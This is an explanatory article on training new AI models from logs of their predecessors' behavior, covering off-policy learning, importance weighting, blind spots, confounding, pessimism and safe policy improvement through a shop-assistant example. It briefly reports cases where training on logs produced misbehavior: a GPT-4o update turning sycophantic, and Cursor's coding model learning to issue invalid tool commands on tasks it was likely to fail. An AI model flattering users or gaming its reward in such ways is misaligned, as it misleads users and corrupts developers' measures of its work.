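# Training AI systems on logs of their predecessors' behavior

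## How one model's behavior becomes the next model's training data

Many AI systems record what people asked, what the system did, and how people reacted. Developers of search engines, advertising systems and recommenders have long trained new versions on such records, and developers of language models now do the same. The data cost little because they are a by-product of normal operation, as Sachdeva, Su and Joachims note in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020). But a system's record covers only the actions that system took. Its behavior therefore limits what a successor can learn from the record, and what anyone can establish about the successor before it is deployed.

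### A shop that replaces its assistant every month

Suppose an online shop uses a language model as its customer-service assistant. On the first of every month, the shop's engineers replace it with a new one they have trained on the previous month's conversations. Fin, which sells a customer-service assistant, does something similar. It trains its models on de-identified data from the assistant's past conversations, and its Apex 2.0 model builds on what the company learned from running Apex 1.0.

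A customer writes that a parcel never arrived, although the courier marked it as delivered. The *situation* is everything the assistant has in front of it at that moment: the message, the conversation so far, the order record. The *action* is what the assistant does next. It can ask the customer to wait three days, issue a refund, or hand the conversation over to a human colleague. The *outcome* is whatever the shop observes afterwards, such as a star rating or a second complaint. (Researchers often write "context" or "state" for the situation, and "reward" for an outcome expressed as a number.)

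A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. A language model is a policy in this sense, because it assigns a probability to every possible reply and the customer sees one draw from that distribution. Say that January's assistant, faced with a missing parcel worth €40, asks the customer to wait with probability 0.70, refunds with probability 0.25 and hands over with probability 0.05. January's policy is then the *behavior policy* (or logging policy) of the January log, meaning the policy in service while the shop recorded it. The probability that this policy gave to the action it actually took is the action's *propensity*. A few lines of the *log* might look like this:

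| Situation | Action | Propensity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parcel, €40 | Ask to wait | 0.70 | Second complaint on day four |
| Missing parcel, €40 | Refund | 0.25 | Five stars |
| Missing parcel, €40, third complaint | Hand over | 0.90 | One star |
| Missing parcel, €40 | Ask to wait | 0.70 | None recorded |

Sachdeva and colleagues define a log as a list of situations, actions, outcomes and propensities. Real logs can be less complete, since most customers leave no rating and the engineers may never have saved the propensities. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the standard tutorial on learning from fixed logs, allows for an unknown behavior policy.

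A *generation* is one round of deploying a model, collecting its log, and training the next model on that log. In each generation, the *predecessor* is the model that produced the log and the *successor* is the model trained on it.

Data are *on-policy* when the model now in training produced them and *off-policy* when a different model did. If the engineers start from January's model and adjust it on January's log, the log is on-policy for the first adjustment and a little less so after each further one. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, tries to keep its data close to on-policy by updating its model quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects user reactions to its coding model, updates the model and puts the update into service. The shop's cycle takes a month, so its training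 is almost entirely off-policy.

### Routes into training

The simplest way to use the log is to pick out conversations that went well and train the successor to produce the same replies in the same situations. Most of the effort goes into choosing the examples. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) at the delivery company Meituan kept a logged conversation only if a screening model checked it against tool results and order facts and found no fault. They also balanced the topics, because one scenario had made up 37.8 percent of the conversations in an early snapshot. At Airbnb, human support agents see two suggested replies while they serve customers and mark the better one. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train on these pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

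*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that selecting outputs in this way (*curation*) and training on them is a form of reinforcement learning, the family of methods that adjust a policy to raise a numerical reward. Imitating a reply a in situation s moves the model's parameters in the direction ∇ log π(a | s), which makes the reply more probable. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, moves them in the direction R · ∇ log π(a | s), where R is the reward. If R = 1 for every reply that passes selection and R = 0 for every reply that fails, the failed replies contribute nothing and the two updates are identical. Whoever selects the examples therefore defines a reward function, possibly without intending to and without anyone having examined what it rewards.

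A second use of the log is to train a *reward model*, which predicts how good an output is. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart emoji that users of its chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1 percent of messages receive one. The team built a set of a million logged replies, raised the share with hearts to 10 percent, and trained a model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. The new chatbot then wrote its own replies during training, and this prediction was part of their score. The predecessor's replies influence the new chatbot only through the prediction, which may be wrong about replies unlike any that users have reacted to. The prediction also favors whatever users tend to reward. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, because users seldom give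 them hearts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please.

Engineers can also skip the reward model and apply reinforcement learning directly to the logged outcomes. Cursor does this in its five-hour cycle, where the reward comes from the reaction of the user who received the reply. When the log is off-policy, the usual correction is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each logged outcome by the ratio of the new policy's probability for that action to the old one's. If January's assistant refunded with probability 0.25 and the candidate for February would refund with probability 0.50, each logged refund counts twice. The results also depend heavily on which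 records the engineers keep. Cursor at first discarded records in which Composer, its coding model, had issued an invalid tool command. Composer was therefore never penalized for invalid commands, and training pushed it towards issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts these records as failures.

The last route doesn't require the developer to have a log. People generate text with a model, discard what doesn't match their intent and publish some of the rest, which the developer of a later model collects from the web. Corrêa and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as a case: OpenAI trained it on web data from after GPT-3's release, which included text that users had made with GPT-3 and thought worth sharing. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 on data that users had shared from both models. Users select this data through what they choose to post, and they are more likely to post a solution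 if it works, and more likely still if it is elegant. Compared with the shop's log, such text has lost nearly everything except the action, including propensities, failed attempts and often the original request.

### Three ways the log can mislead

January's assistant never offered to send a replacement parcel, so its log doesn't show whether customers would have preferred one to a refund. This is the problem of *coverage*, and an action to which the behavior policy gave zero probability is an *unsupported action*. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the difficulty of learning from a fixed log to this problem, because the consequences of untaken actions are unknown and the learner cannot try them. Situations can be missing as well as actions. If February's assistant starts asking customers whether a neighbor might have taken the parcel, it will receive answers that appear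 nowhere in January's log. A language model may still handle them sensibly because of what it has learned about parcels and neighbors elsewhere, but the log can't be used to check whether it does.

*Confounding* is harder to spot, because the log contains data that look informative. January's assistant tends to hand over the angriest customers, who give low ratings whatever happens to them. Handovers in the log therefore have low ratings, and a model fitted to those ratings will predict that handing over makes customers unhappy. Anger is a *confounder* because it influenced both the action and the outcome. If the log includes the angry messages, the engineers can remove the distortion from anger by comparing handovers with refunds among equally angry customers. They can't do this for influences missing from the log, such as a fraud warning on the account that the assistant could read but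 the shop never copied into the log. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes this sort of confounding in the advertising data of Microsoft's search engine Bing.

Training on logs also creates a *feedback loop*. Suppose February's assistant has learned from January's ratings that refunds please people, and now refunds nine in ten missing parcels. February's log will contain few customers who were asked to wait, so the engineers who train March's assistant will have little evidence on when waiting was the better choice. Customers also adapt. As they learn that the shop refunds on request, false reports of missing parcels increase. Bottou and colleagues describe the same chain in advertising, where today's placements affect whether users come back, what advertisers bid later, and what data the next models learn from. The loop can also help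 expose mistakes. If the generous refunds were a mistake, February's log is the first that could show it, because no earlier assistant had given them on such a scale.

### Matching, beating and certifying

How much these problems matter depends on what the shop wants from the successor. At minimum, it might want a cheaper or faster model that behaves like the old one. To learn to match its predecessor, the successor needs examples of situations and actions but not outcomes, and the log has the most examples of whatever the predecessor did most often. Confounding hardly matters because the shop isn't trying to learn what effects the actions had.

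Even so, small errors can compound when a model copies the behavior in a log. Levine and colleagues restate a bound on these errors. Suppose a conversation has H steps, and the copy chooses wrongly with probability ε in situations like those in the log. A mistake at any step can lead to situations that the log does not cover, where the copy may go on making mistakes for up to H further steps. The worst-case expected number of mistakes therefore grows as H × ε × H, or H²ε. If the engineers could instead collect correct actions for the situations that the copy itself gets into, it would grow only as Hε. For a conversation of 20 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, these formulas give 4 and 0.2 mistakes, ignoring constant factors.

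Jiang and colleagues trained a model to imitate filtered conversations, mostly from the model it was to replace, but it performed worse than the older model. It had a confirmed failure in 6.42 percent of simulated test conversations, against 4.60 percent for the older model, and satisfaction among live customers was 4.6 percentage points lower. Jiang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to rare situations that arise only once a model is live and has to deal with the results of its own behavior. That explanation is plausible, but neither comparison isolates it, because the new model was mid-sized and the older one was a frontier model.

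A successor can outperform its predecessor only by acting differently in some cases. Finding those cases from the log requires a record of outcomes and some variety in the predecessor's actions. Suppose waiting settled 60 percent of the €40 cases where it was tried, refunds 90 percent and handovers 80 percent. January's assistant, with its mix of the three, settled 0.70 × 60 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.05 × 80 = 68.5 percent. A successor that always refunds would settle 90 percent, using only an action already in the log. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this filtering, where a log that mixes good and bad behavior can yield a policy better than the one that produced it.

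The arithmetic assumes that the refunds caused the cases to settle. If January's assistant refunded mainly the easy cases, the 90 percent rate will not hold in February. This confounding is harmless when the new model only copies the old one, but here it determines whether the improvement is real. The choice of outcome also matters, because a column headed "settled" leaves out what the refunds cost. Filtering also can't reveal a better action that the log doesn't contain. If replacement parcels would have settled 97 percent of cases but January's assistant never sent any, the log holds no evidence of it. Levine and colleagues treat this as a limit that no learning method can remove, and for the rest of their tutorial they assume that the log covers the good actions well enough.

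Suppose the shop also wants to know, before the first of February, that the new assistant is safe to release. *Certifying* a successor means showing this in advance with a stated level of confidence. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) argues that nobody should deploy a treatment policy learned from hospital records without a quantified assurance that it improves on current care. Certifying a successor requires more evidence from the log than building one that beats its predecessor, because a successor can be better through luck or good generalization even when the log doesn't prove it. The evidence has to cover every action the successor might take with any real frequency, including new mistakes that its predecessor never made. It also has to cover rare events, because a failure in one conversation out of 10,000 barely changes an average rating but may be the reason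 not to release.

Developers who want such assurance usually add something to the log. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take the openings of conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model, let the candidate model write the next reply, and count the bad replies. This makes up for the log's lack of coverage for a single reply, but it does not show how the user would have answered that reply. It can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million (the chance is about one in ten). At the bank Nubank, engineers test customer-service agents in simulated conversations, using stand-ins for any tool that would change a real account. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes this as a way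 to catch bad candidates early, and bases the decision to deploy on outcomes observed among live customers.

### More conversations from the same assistant

Collecting a bigger log fills some gaps but not others. January's assistant handed over 5 percent of the ordinary €40 cases, so 1,000 such cases give about 50 handovers and 100,000 give about 5,000, enough to measure their results closely. For replacement parcels, the expected count is zero at either log size. Sachdeva and colleagues call such gaps blind spots and prove that a standard learning method can settle on a bad policy even with unlimited data from the same behavior policy.

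More data does not remove confounding. If angry customers make handovers look bad in 1,000 conversations, they will make them look just as bad in a million, and the wrong figure will have a narrower margin of error. More data also does not correct the bias in ratings that come mostly from one kind of customer.

The engineers need different behavior in the log. They could have the assistant offer a replacement in one case out of fifty, chosen at random. This is called *exploration*, and they would learn more about replacements from a few hundred such cases than from years of the old log. Random choice also keeps anger or a hidden fraud warning from influencing which customers get the offer. However, some customers would receive what may be the worse treatment, and in a hospital or a bank the potential harm can be too great to justify the trial.

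## What a log can prove about actions the predecessor rarely took

Before releasing February's assistant, the shop's engineers want to estimate how well it would have served January's customers. They can compute an estimate from the log using importance weighting, and the arithmetic shows which claims about a successor a log can support.

### Reweighting January's cases

Suppose the candidate for February would ask customers in €40 cases to wait with probability 0.20, refund with probability 0.50 and hand over with probability 0.30. January's probabilities were 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The importance-weighted estimate of the candidate's value is

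V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | sᵢ)] × rᵢ

where π is the candidate, π₀ is the behavior policy, n is the number of records, and rᵢ is the outcome of record i (here 1 if the case settled and 0 if it didn't). Among 1,000 cases, the log has about 700 waits with a weight of 2/7, 250 refunds with a weight of 2, and 50 handovers with a weight of 6. At the settlement rates assumed earlier (60, 90 and 80 percent), the weighted sum is 120 + 450 + 240 = 810, so the estimate is 81 percent. The candidate would indeed settle 0.20 × 60 + 0.50 × 90 + 0.30 × 80 = 81 percent.

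The match follows from the formula. In situation s, the predecessor takes action a with probability π₀(a | s), and the formula multiplies the outcome by π(a | s) / π₀(a | s). The two π₀ terms cancel and leave π(a | s) × δ(s, a), where δ(s, a) is the average outcome of that action in that situation. Summed over actions, this is the candidate's value, so the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average over many logs of the same kind. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that interpreting the estimate as what the candidate would have caused requires further assumptions, including that the recorded history accounts for whatever influenced both actions and outcomes.

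The estimate is correct on average but imprecise. Handovers are 30 percent of what the candidate would do but only 5 percent of the log, so about 50 of the 1,000 logged conversations carry 30 percent of the total weight. The standard error is about 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if 1,000 customers had dealt with the candidate itself. For this candidate, 1,000 logged conversations therefore give about the same precision as 90 live ones. If January's assistant had handed over in only 0.5 percent of conversations, the log would contain about five handovers, each with a weight of 60.

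### Blind spots

The cancellation fails when π₀(a | s) is zero. An unsupported action never enters the log, so its term is missing from the sum and no weight can restore it. Sachdeva and colleagues give the resulting bias as

bias = −E[ Σ π(a | s) δ(s, a) ], summed over the unsupported actions in each situation.

The estimate treats every unsupported action as if it earned zero reward. The scale engineers use to record rewards determines whether that makes the action look good or bad.

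Their example has rewards between −1 and 0. A good policy is worth −0.1, and a bad one is worth −0.7 and puts 0.6 of its probability on unsupported actions. Suppose the good policy uses only supported actions and each unsupported action earns −1. The unsupported actions then contribute −0.6 to the bad policy's value, and the supported ones contribute −0.1. The estimate leaves out the −0.6, so the estimated values of both policies approach −0.1 as the log grows, and the learner may pick either.

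If the engineers add 1 to every reward, the scale runs from 0 to 1. This changes nothing about which policy is better, but it does change the estimates:

| Policy | True value (−1 to 0) | Estimate | True value (0 to 1) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, fully supported | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bad, 0.6 unsupported | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

On the new scale, zero is the worst possible reward, so the estimate gives the blind spot the lowest possible value. That happens to be right here, but it would be badly wrong for replacement parcels that settle 97 percent of cases, because the estimate would count them as settling none. Recording a complaint as −1 and its absence as 0 will therefore push a shop's successor system towards untried actions, while recording a settled case as 1 and an unsettled one as 0 will push it away from them. In an experiment with image data, Sachdeva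 and colleagues found that moving the rewards from the 0-to-1 scale to the −1-to-0 scale sharply worsened the policies that plain importance weighting produced.

Their Theorem 1 generalizes the example. They define a policy's *support divergence* as the average probability it puts on unsupported actions. For any set of candidate policies that includes the predecessor, there is some pattern of rewards under which a learner with unlimited data can choose a policy that falls short of the best one by at least

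(highest reward − lowest reward) × (largest support divergence in the set).

This describes the worst case, and a particular shop may be luckier. But one candidate with a large blind spot is enough to weaken the guarantee for the whole set, and modern neural networks can represent many candidates.

### Three ways to handle unsupported actions

The most direct remedy is to forbid unsupported actions. The engineers set the candidate's probability for each one to zero and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Importance weighting is then unbiased, but the successor can never send a replacement in a situation where its predecessor wouldn't have, even if the log has many replacements in similar situations. The system must also compute the predecessor's probabilities for each new customer to know which actions are allowed. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that after several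 rounds it would have to consult the whole sequence of earlier logging policies. To run December's assistant, the engineers might have to keep every assistant since January in working order.

The engineers can instead fill in the missing rewards. If they are cautious, they enter the lowest possible reward for every unsupported action, which is the same as plain importance weighting when the scale starts at zero. A bolder option is to train a model on the logged rewards and use its predictions. The bias then equals the model's average error on the unsupported actions, weighted by how often the candidate takes them, and the engineers can't measure that error from the log. When Sachdeva and colleagues hid some of the input features from the prediction model, the policies that relied on it became substantially worse.

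They prefer to limit the total probability a policy may put on unsupported actions. They prove that a policy's average importance weight and its support divergence sum to one in expectation. A candidate that sends replacements 40 percent of the time will have an average weight of about 0.60 on January's log, so the engineers can detect the missing support from the logged propensities without running the old model. The engineers then accept only policies whose average weight is close enough to one. In training, this amounts to adding a tuned constant to every reward, so the result no longer depends on where the reward scale places zero.

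Unsupported actions can still shift the estimate by up to 0.05 if rewards range from 0 to 1 and the limit is 0.05. The average weight is also hard to estimate when some supported actions are very rare. If the smallest nonzero propensity is 0.01, their bound requires about 7.4 million records to guarantee an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. The bound is conservative, and their method did well on both data sets they tried, labeled images and credit-card transactions. But both data sets consist of single decisions, whereas a support conversation is a sequence of decisions.

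### Pessimism about rare actions

Actions that the predecessor took once or twice raise a different problem, because the log does contain an outcome for them. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show how this can mislead a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward. If a mediocre action appears once and happens to succeed, it has a perfect record, so the learner may pick it over a better action. For every log size from 500 records up, they construct a problem in which the best action makes up over 90 percent of the log, but the learner's choice still earns nearly 0.3 less than the best action on average, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

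Their remedy is pessimism. The learner subtracts a penalty from each action's average and chooses the action with the highest result. For single decisions the penalty is √(log(2A/δ) / 2N), where A is the number of possible actions, N is how often the action appears, and δ is the chance of error the engineers will accept. Suppose that January's assistant had sent replacements in 2 of 1,000 cases and both had settled. With A = 4 and δ = 0.05, the figures in percent are:

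| Action | Cases | Settled | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask to wait | 698 | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Refund | 250 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Hand over | 50 | 80 | 23 | 57 |
| Replacement | 2 | 100 | 113 | −13 |

A learner that compares averages would switch to replacements based on two cases, while the pessimistic learner chooses refunds. If replacements really are better, pessimism delays the switch. If replacements settle 97 percent of cases and January's assistant keeps sending them at the same rate, their lower bound exceeds that of refunds only after about 215,000 cases, around 430 of them replacements.

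### From single decisions to conversations

In a conversation, an action also affects which situations come next, so the log must cover the situations the new policy would lead to as well as its actions. A policy's *concentrability coefficient* C is the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all situations s and actions a. Here d(s, a) is the share of its time that the policy spends taking action a in situation s, with later steps discounted, and μ(s, a) is the share of the log made up of that pair. A policy that always refunds in the €40 cases has C = 1/0.25 = 4. If a good conversation requires five such choices in a row, and each leads to a situation that only that choice can produce, then one logged conversation in 4⁵ = 1,024 follows the whole path and C = 1,024.

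Older theory required a small coefficient for every possible policy. *Single-policy concentrability* requires it only for the policy the learner hopes to match, usually the best one. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that this weaker condition suffices for a pessimistic algorithm, which works as follows:

1. For each action in each situation, count the records, average the rewards, and estimate from the log which situations follow.
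2. Give every situation a starting value of zero.
3. Compute each action's value as its average reward, minus a penalty that shrinks with the square root of its count, plus γ times the estimated value of what follows. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps matter.
4. Set each situation's value to that of its best action, but keep the previous value and choice if the new value is no higher.
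5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about log N / (1 − γ) times, where N is the number of records, and return the final choices.

Because the penalties carry over from one pass to the next, a common action also loses value if it leads to situations that the log covers poorly. Their Theorem 6 bounds how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one, on average and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors:

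shortfall ≤ √( S × C / ((1 − γ)⁵ × N) )

Here S is the number of distinct situations. Halving the shortfall takes four times the data, and a log that covers the best policy half as well must be twice as long. The data needed also rises steeply with conversation length. With 1,000 situations, C = 4 and an effective length of 20 steps (γ = 0.95), reducing the shortfall to 1 out of a possible 20 would take about 13 billion records. Rashidinejad and colleagues believe a sharper analysis could reduce this number, and their lower bound, which applies to every method, is about 24 million for the same case. When C is very close to 1, the predecessor already acts almost optimally, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as it does for imitation, instead of 1/√N.

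If the best policy uses an unsupported action, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Steier states that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. The pessimistic learner can still compete with any policy that the log covers. In the shop, it could learn to refund every time (C = 4) even if sending replacements (C = ∞) were better. If the best policy needs unsupported actions only in a small share of cases, the loss is limited to that share. The engineers can't tell from the log which situation they are in, because they would have to know the best policy first. For this reason, Sachdeva and colleagues object that coverage of the best policy is an untestable assumption.

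### When good coverage is not enough

The bound above also grows with the number of situations. Two customers almost never write the same message, so a learner has to generalize, and theorists model this by giving the learner a class of functions to choose from. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proves that a small class containing the right function isn't enough, even with a log that covers every policy well.

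In their construction, the learner makes one choice, between a safe action with a known reward and a risky one. The risky action leads to one of a huge number of intermediate situations, and from there to a win or a loss. The log also contains intermediate situations that the risky action can never reach, and nothing marks them as different. Those lead either to the same loss or to a third ending whose reward never appears in the log. Now compare two possible worlds:

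| | Share of situations that are reachable | Chance of a win from these | Chance of the third ending from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| World B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The safe action is better in world A and the risky one in world B, but in both worlds, 1/8 of the endings across all the intermediate situations are wins, 3/8 are the third ending, and 1/2 are losses. The learner can tell the worlds apart only by seeing some of the same intermediate situations more than once, which becomes rare as their number grows. The function class here contains only two functions, one of them correct, and the coverage coefficient is at most 16 for every policy. Even so, the number of records any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of situations.

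Foster and colleagues call the cause *over-coverage*, because the trouble comes from records irrelevant to the decision. The shop could create over-coverage by mixing scripted test conversations into its log. Leaving out artificial records isn't a complete defense. In a second theorem, they prove that when a log consists entirely of behavior by real policies, the required number of records must grow either with the number of situations or exponentially in the coverage coefficient or the effective length.

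These are worst cases, and known algorithms succeed under stronger conditions on the function class. The obstacle also disappears if each action has only one possible consequence. Writing a single reply meets this condition, because the model appends each new word to the text so far. But the customer could answer that reply in more than one way, so the difficulty returns as soon as the conversation has a second turn.

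### Why long replies strain the method

A language model gives every possible word some probability, so few replies are strictly unsupported, but most are so improbable that no log will ever contain them. The replies that a log does contain are also hard to reweight. The model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a reply's importance weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Small differences between the candidate and the predecessor therefore compound, and one reply can count for more than thousands of others together. If the candidate gives each of 500 tokens 1.02 times the probability that the predecessor gave it, the reply's weight is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. At 0.98 times, the weight is about 0.00004.

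How often this happens depends on whether the small differences are in the same direction. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the variance of the weight when the token ratios are independent. The variance is the product of (1 + χ²) over all tokens, minus 1, where χ² is the average squared distance of a token's ratio from 1. If the ratios typically differ from 1 by 2 percent in either direction, most of the differences cancel and the variance over 500 tokens is only 0.22. If they typically differ by 14 percent, the variance is about 20,000, and the engineers would need about two million replies to estimate even the average weight with a standard error of 0.1. *VESPO* (2026) describes plain importance weighting of whole replies as impractical because the variance grows exponentially with length.

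Developers therefore use approximations. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, weights each token by its own ratio and ignores those of earlier tokens. As *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains, this corrects the choice of the next token given the stored text before it, but that text is still what the old model would have written. The remaining error grows with the total drift between the models over the sequence. Another method, GSPO, takes the geometric mean of the ratios, which turns the weight of 20,000 into 1.02. A 100-token reply with the same ratios would also get 1.02, although its true weight is about 7.

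Zhang and colleagues propose weighting each token by the product of the ratios up to and including that token. They prove that this is unbiased and has lower variance than using the weight of the whole reply. Late tokens in a long reply can still have very large weights, so they limit the weights to a range that widens with the token's position, which reintroduces some bias. Their proof also assumes a separate measure of how good each token was, but their experiments use one score for the whole reply. The method had better average results than GRPO and GSPO on mathematics problems. This is evidence for reusing replies from a slightly older version of the same model, but a month-old log from a different model is a much harder case.

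### Staying close to a reference model

Many training methods include a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference's. The learner maximizes average reward minus 1/η times this divergence, so a small η means a strong penalty. The policy that does best under the penalty has a simple form:

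π*(a | s) is proportional to π_ref(a | s) × exp(η × r(s, a))

With January's assistant as the reference and η = 5, the best February policy would ask customers to wait with probability 0.36, refund with probability 0.57 and hand over with probability 0.07. It would settle about 79 percent of cases, compared with 68.5 percent for January's assistant and 90 percent for always refunding. The probability of sending a replacement parcel stays at zero, however good replacements are. With rewards between 0 and 1, no action can become more than e^η times as likely as before (about 148 times for η = 5), so the coverage coefficient is always finite.

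In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) work out how much data this saves for single decisions. Under a strong penalty, the shortfall of a pessimistic learner shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. Under a weak penalty, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it would with no penalty. They prove that no method can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors. To reduce the shortfall tenfold, a shop with a strong penalty needs ten times as much data, rather than the hundred times it would need with a weak one.

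The saving applies only when the shortfall is measured against the best policy under the penalty, as Ji and colleagues do, so in the example the learner quickly approaches 79 percent rather than 90. They also assume that the reference model produced the log. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a related result for a penalty that measures the divergence in the opposite direction, where the log again need only cover the best policy.

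*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) drops the assumption about the log and extends the analysis to sequences of decisions. If February's engineers start from a newly released base model and penalize departures from it, January's log no longer automatically covers the target. January's assistant must have given some probability to everything the new base model might do in the situations that the best policy reaches. The paper proves the faster rate with and without pessimism, but only the guarantee without it includes a factor of exp(ηH(H + 1)) for sequences of H steps. For five steps and η = 1, this factor is e³⁰, or about ten trillion.

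### Safe policy improvement

*Safe policy improvement* is a precise form of the certification the engineers want before release. It means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the successor's average outcome falls below the predecessor's by no more than a small tolerance fixed in advance.

One way to get this assurance is to test a finished candidate. The candidate at the start of this section had an estimated value of 81 percent with a standard error of 4.1 points. The usual approximation gives a 95 percent lower bound of about 74 percent, which is above January's 68.5 percent. With 100 cases instead of 1,000, the bound would be about 59 percent, and the engineers should keep the old assistant because the bound is below January's value. The approximation is risky when a few records have large weights. A stricter bound that holds for any distribution of outcomes would need about 3,500 cases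 to exceed 68.5 percent. Engineers who use the same log to select the best of many candidates also need to set aside a separate part of it for the test, or they will tend to pick a candidate that was merely lucky. Steier recommends requiring candidates to pass a formal test of this kind and advises against deploying at all while coverage is poor.

The other way is to build caution into the training. Pessimism already does this, since the log always covers the policy that produced it. *Baseline bootstrapping*, which Laroche and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the predecessor more directly. Wherever the log has fewer than a set number of records of an action in a situation, the successor gives that action the same probability as the predecessor did. It can redistribute the remaining probability among the well-documented actions. If the shop requires 100 records, the 1,000 cases include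 enough examples of waiting and refunds, but only 50 handovers. The successor therefore still hands over with probability 0.05, refunds with probability 0.95, and settles 89.5 percent of cases.

The two approaches differ most in unusual situations. Suppose three customers in January wrote that a product had injured them, and the assistant handed all three to a human colleague. Three records are too few for a reliable estimate of how well the handover works. A pessimistic learner penalizes the handover heavily but has no better-supported alternative, so its choice depends on details of the penalty. Baseline bootstrapping keeps the handover. It would also keep a bad response, because it assumes that the predecessor's behavior is an acceptable default where data are scarce.

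In these guarantees, "safe" describes the average recorded outcome for customers like those in the log. That average can rise while one group of customers fares worse, and it excludes any harm the shop doesn't record. The guarantees are especially weak for rare disasters. If none of 100,000 logged conversations ended in disaster, the true rate under the old assistant could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, at 95 percent confidence. For an action that appears 250 times without incident, the rate could be as high as 1.2 percent, and the successor may take that action far more often. The guarantees also require rewards to lie in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, so even a ruinous outcome counts as no worse than 0. Outcomes that would bankrupt the shop therefore need to be recorded and limited separately.

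### Exploring only what the log leaves out

The engineers can learn about replacement parcels only through exploration. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes running live trials only for actions that the log doesn't cover well. The engineers first list the actions with enough records and fix their predicted rewards from the log. For each new customer, the algorithm compares these predictions with the highest plausible reward of every other action. If one of the poorly covered actions has the highest value, the algorithm tries it and updates its estimate from the result. Otherwise it chooses the action with the highest prediction from the log and needs no new feedback.

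They bound the *regret*, which is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. Ignoring constants, it grows as

ε(T − T′) + √((K − L) × T′)

where T is the number of customers, T′ the number of live trials, K the number of actions, L the number that the log covers well, and ε the largest error in the fixed predictions. Learning entirely from live trials gives √(KT). With 10,000 customers, four actions of which three are well covered, and 400 live trials, an error of 0.01 gives 96 + 20 = 116, against 200 without the log. An error of 0.05 gives 500, so a log that is slightly wrong can do more harm than no log. The algorithm never corrects the fixed predictions, and the losses from them add up with every customer.

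A second version of the algorithm saves further trials by keeping a logged action when no alternative looks likely to earn a higher reward. Both versions assume that each action's reward is a linear function of the situation's measured features, which is plausible for some recommendation tasks but much less so for open conversation. They also rely on optimism about uncertain rewards, unlike the offline methods, which rely on pessimism. An action absent from the log has the widest range of plausible rewards, so the algorithm will try it early, even if the predecessor avoided it because it was dangerous.

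## When the log hides why the predecessor acted or what would have followed

Importance weighting corrects for how often the predecessor took each action. It can also correct for the predecessor's reasons, but only if the team running the predecessor saved the necessary data at the time.

### A risk flag missing from the log

Take the fraud warning that January's assistant could read but that never reached the log. Suppose 200 of 1,000 conversations came from accounts with such a risk flag. The assistant handed over 90 percent of these and 10 percent of the rest. Flagged cases are harder to settle whoever handles them:

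| | Conversations | Settled when handed over | Settled when not handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 90 of 180 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Not flagged | 800 | 76 of 80 (95%) | 648 of 720 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 166 of 260 (64%) | 652 of 740 (88%) |

Without the flag, the engineers have only the bottom row. They infer from it that a handover lowers the chance of settling a case by 24 percentage points, so they train February's assistant never to hand over and expect it to settle 88 percent of cases. It would actually settle 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 90 = 76 percent, less than the 81.8 percent January's assistant settled. Handing everyone over would settle 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 95 = 86 percent.

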